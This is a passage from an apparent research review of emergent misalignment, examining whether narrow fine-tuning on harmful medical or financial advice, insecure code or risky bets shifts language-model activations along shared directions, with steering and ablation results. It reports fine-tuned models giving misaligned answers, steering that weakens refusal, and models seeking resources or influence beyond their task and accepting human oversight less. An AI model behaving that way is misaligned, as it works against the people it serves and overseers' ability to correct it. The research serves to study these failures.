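| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
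| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

In Qwen, the direction for bad medical advice was closer to the direction for bad taste in music than to the direction for the same medical advice written as code. Much of the similarity among the directions from the original three data sets may therefore come from their shared format, in which a user asks for advice and the model replies. A study of risky choices would face the same problem, because questions about money and health that both end in "A or B" also share a format.

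*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misaligned behaviour spread more evenly across subjects than across kinds of task. For instance, models trained on misaligned tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts in other subjects than models trained on misaligned critiques were.

Li and colleagues also tried the removal test on the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. They did not report the effect of removing a random direction, so the rise might only show that the removal disturbed the model, but removing the code direction did not reduce misaligned answers as removing the medical one did.

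### Why training might favour a general change

A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice can fit the data by learning to give bad advice either about finance only or about everything. The data neither requires nor penalises the general solution, while to learn the narrow one, the model must make its new behaviour depend on the topic.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 paper in which Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is easier to reach because it is more efficient and more stable. Roughly, a smaller change to the model achieves a given fit to the data, and small disturbances to that change harm the fit less.

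Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules to look for narrower solutions, but found none. Runs that fitted the training data better were also more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 on 320 questions. On those questions, no run beat another by more than 1.5 points out of 100 on alignment while also fitting the training data better.

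The same argument might apply to risky choices. If the original model already computes one quantity for how attractive risk is, changing it for all risks should be easier than changing it only for bets. But if the model handles financial and medical risks separately, the general solution would require several changes and might be harder. The argument explains why training would use a shared direction if there is one, but it can't show that there is. Adding cautious medical choices to a training set of risky bets would help test this, because the general solution would no longer fit the data. If the model then learned both dispositions about as quickly as it learned bets alone, a single direction would explain its choices poorly.

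### A contrast between reckless and cautious speakers

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for a shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning on harmful data. It took a response written under a neutral prompt and ran it through the model twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical in both runs, the difference in activations should reflect how the model represents the speaker.

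For each of four domains, the paper kept the four main axes of these differences. The overlap between domains averaged 0.51, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.0008. Contrasts in writing style overlapped more, at 0.80, but about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

Three results connect this subspace to fine-tuning:

- Removing it from the activations throughout training on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%.
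- Removing it only after training eliminated 36% of the misalignment.
- Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length produced none.

The removal during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment can't distinguish blocking that learning from blocking its spread to other behavior.

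The paper also compared the shifts of three published fine-tunes, on medical, financial and sports advice. An index of how far they pointed the same way reached 0.90, against 0.11 for random LoRAs. Random LoRAs share no training format, so this comparison doesn't rule out the problem in the example with a cosine of 0.9. Elsewhere, the paper used a mixture of harmless data from four domains as a control. Training on it raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115 units, almost as much as the 128 units from a harmful mixture. But 1.0% of the answers from the model trained on harmless data were misaligned, compared with 26.9% from the model trained on harmful data. Only a small share of the rise in log-probability therefore mattered for behaviour.

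The contrast between reckless and cautious speakers is the closest thing in this literature to an independently built direction for risk attitude. Anyone with a copy of the model could apply it to gambles, but the experiments with it measured harmful answers rather than choices between a gamble and a sure sum.

### Shared components and transplanted vectors

Fine-tuned models could move along the same direction because of changes in different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir therefore looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the medical, financial and sports data. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's changed output moved the original model along that copy's misalignment direction.

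Three heads were among the top five in all three copies, whereas random rankings would share about 0.001 heads on average. Two of the three sit just below the layer where Haseeb and Tahir measured the effect, though, so they might rank highly after any fine-tuning. Each copy's top five heads do affect its behaviour. Restoring their original outputs cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Restoring random heads in the same layers had little effect.

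They then transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, the transplanted outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The tests used only nine prompts, and all the fixed answers came from the medical copy. Still, this is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than cosine similarity.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* added whole activation shifts from fine-tuning to the original model's activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding the average shift from insecure-code training raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 23% on one benchmark and 35% on another. Shifts from medical, financial and sports training also raised the rate, while a shift from training on secure code had no comparable effect.

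Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, which the original model nearly always refuses. The vectors may therefore work by weakening refusal. Fine-tunes on different data could all weaken refusal without sharing anything about money, medicine or sport. Most studies of emergent misalignment use open questions that nobody would refuse to answer, which avoids this ambiguity.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a single fine-tune moves activations the same way on unrelated prompts as on the training prompts. They found the main axes of the shifts on training prompts and used them to reconstruct the shift on each unrelated prompt. With 128 axes, the cosine between the reconstructed and true shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9, whereas a random subspace of that size in 5,120 dimensions would give about 0.16. The reconstruction improved steadily as they added axes, so a single direction does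 not describe the whole shift, even within one fine-tune.

A shift in activations may also fail to appear in behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. Readings of the model's activations moved steadily as that share grew. But when the model reasoned before answering, its answers stayed like those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three quarters. With reasoning switched off, the answers moved steadily too. A test of whether training on bets makes a model bolder about medicine could therefore miss a shared shift if it used only answers written after reasoning.

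### Harmful financial advice and a taste for gambles

There are several reasons not to treat fine-tuning on risky financial advice as training in risk-taking, or its overlap with fine-tuning on bad medical advice as evidence of a shared risk direction.

The model gives advice instead of choosing for itself. An adviser who tells a pensioner to put everything into one volatile stock might never make that investment himself. The advice may reflect indifference to the client, ignorance or a wish to do harm, none of which implies that the adviser likes gambles.

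Bad advice also leads to bad outcomes on average, whereas the risky option in Wang and colleagues' meme question could be the better one. A risk-neutral agent would consider it a mistake to recommend a poor investment to someone who can't afford to lose, and a mildly risk-seeking agent often would too.

Bad medical advice can be far too cautious rather than risky. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and supplements affect eligibility to give blood. The model wrongly replies that they rule it out immediately and that the user should avoid both for at least six months. If the medical data contain much advice like this, the cosine of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions is more likely to reflect bad advice in general than boldness.

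The effects on behaviour fit this too. Kaplan found that harmful advice made models more likely to seek resources or influence beyond what their task needed and to comply with harmful requests, neither of which is a preference for uncertain outcomes.

Training on financial advice that is harmful because it is too cautious would distinguish between the two explanations. Such advice could be for a young worker to keep all their savings in cash, or to turn down an employer's pension contributions for fear of a market crash. If the resulting shift resembled the one from risky advice, the shared part would reflect harm. If the two shifts pointed in opposite directions after the effect of harmless advice was subtracted, it would reflect risk.

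### A persona, a preference signal or a family of directions

Even if fine-tunes on different risky choices did move activations the same way, the shared part might not be a risk attitude.

Fine-tuning might change the model's persona. On this account, the model treats the training examples as evidence about what kind of character is speaking, and continues as that character everywhere. A model trained on risky bets would become bold about medicine because bold gamblers in its pretraining text tend to be bold about other things. Qwen2.5-14B's representations of reckless and cautious speakers support this account, since they existed before the fine-tuning and affected its results.

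Li and colleagues argue against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model misaligned by giving it a new persona. They found that fine-tuned models responded more harmfully to prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead told models to play an evil character, the correlations were inconsistent, ranging from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. These results are good evidence against a complete switch to a new character, but weaker evidence against a persona that comes in degrees, because prompts that resemble the training data might evoke it more strongly.

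The shared part might instead be a general preference signal, a measure of how good an option is, regardless of why it is good. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* provides the best evidence that models have one. The paper had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to fit a score to each task, and trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. The predictions correlated with the fitted scores at 0.87 on new tasks and at 0.83 on topics left out of the probe's training.

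Adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other moved the model's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. Random directions had no effect. The same direction also controlled choices when the model played other characters, including an evil one whose preferences were slightly opposed to the default assistant's (a correlation of −0.15). The probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the evil character's preferences, but that was better than assuming the character shared the assistant's preferences.

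A preference signal like this could make risk-taking learned in fine-tuning spread to other kinds of choices, even without a direction for risk attitude. If each option's risk feeds into one overall score, training could change how much risk raises or lowers that score, which would change choices wherever the model recognises risk. Adding the preference direction everywhere wouldn't do this, because it would raise the scores of risky and safe options alike. So the near-constant vector that Wang and colleagues found would have to act on the step that turns risk into preference. Running the preference probe on each option's tokens before and after fine-tuning on bets would show whether the scores of risky medical options rise along with those of risky bets.

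The signal generalizes only to a limited extent. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract calls the representation "largely shared across personas", while a revised version says only that some preference information transfers. In Qwen-3.5-122B, steering did not produce the same large changes in choice, and probes did not transfer between the default assistant and a copy fine-tuned to be sadistic. Choice fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a probe built on the original model might stop working on the fine-tuned model. The paper also found several perpendicular directions that track preferences, so it doesn't claim its direction is unique.

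The remaining possibility is a family of related directions, some shared by many domains and others specific to one subject or format. This best fits the intermediate cosines, such as the 0.46 between medical advice and the same advice written as code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports a result that also fits: restricting the steering vectors to a few dimensions weakened their effect, which levelled off only at about ten dimensions. Kaplan's broader preliminary test also supports this view. Its overall misalignment score didn't change after fine-tuning, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly changed, which would be odd if one quantity controlled all three.

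A family of directions is also the easiest explanation to fit to any result, because we can add directions until it matches the data. We can get firm predictions from it only after specifying the directions and measuring how each one affects choices before fine-tuning.

### Do risk and impatience share a direction?

No published study appears to compare a risk direction with an impatience direction in the same model. The main studies of each used different models, so their published vectors can't be compared by cosine similarity.

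The closest experiment is in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had Llama-3.1-8B divide $100 between itself and a stranger and built a steering vector from the difference between a "generous" and a "selfish" decision maker. The vector also changed the model's choices in other social games. In one, the model could send money to a partner who might return some of it. Generous steering raised the share it sent from 16% to 43%, and selfish steering lowered it to 3%.

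They also applied the generosity vector to two tasks without a partner, because social preferences may correlate with risk and time preferences in people. In one, the model divides $100 between cash and an asset that is equally likely to double or become worthless. In the other, it divides $100 between cash today and an investment that pays 10% more in a year. Their discussion covers only the social games, and a generosity vector couldn't show directly whether risk attitude and impatience overlap. But the two tasks would work well for testing that overlap, because they share a format and each measures one disposition with one number.

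The sign of the overlap would be as informative as its size. A reckless persona should be both risk-seeking and impatient, so pushing the model towards risk should make it choose earlier payments. Two other explanations predict that it would choose later ones. A preference for large numbers could look like risk-seeking when the model chooses between gambles and like patience when it chooses between payment dates. The model may also treat delay as a kind of risk, since promised money might never arrive.

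Suppose a model acts as if $100 promised in a year has an 80% chance of arriving, and doesn't otherwise discount delayed rewards. By the formula from the first section, a risk-neutral model values the promise at $80, while one with r = 0.5 values it at 100 × 0.8², or $64. Making the model more risk-averse therefore makes it look more impatient, even though its attitude to time hasn't changed. This may explain why Dhoot and colleagues' character-trained models prefer immediate rewards. Stating that the later payment is guaranteed would help separate risk aversion from impatience.

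A low cosine between the risk and time directions would not settle whether risk attitude and impatience share a mechanism either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that their direction for time preference was perpendicular to a direction for whether the model's answers were reliable, yet both followed the same curved structure in activation space. Steering along the risk and time directions and measuring both kinds of choice would be more informative than the angle between them. If a risk vector changed decisions about guaranteed future payments, and a time vector changed decisions about gambles that pay immediately, risk attitude and impatience would share at least part of a mechanism. The test should also include a vector for large numbers, because such a vector could produce both effects on its own.
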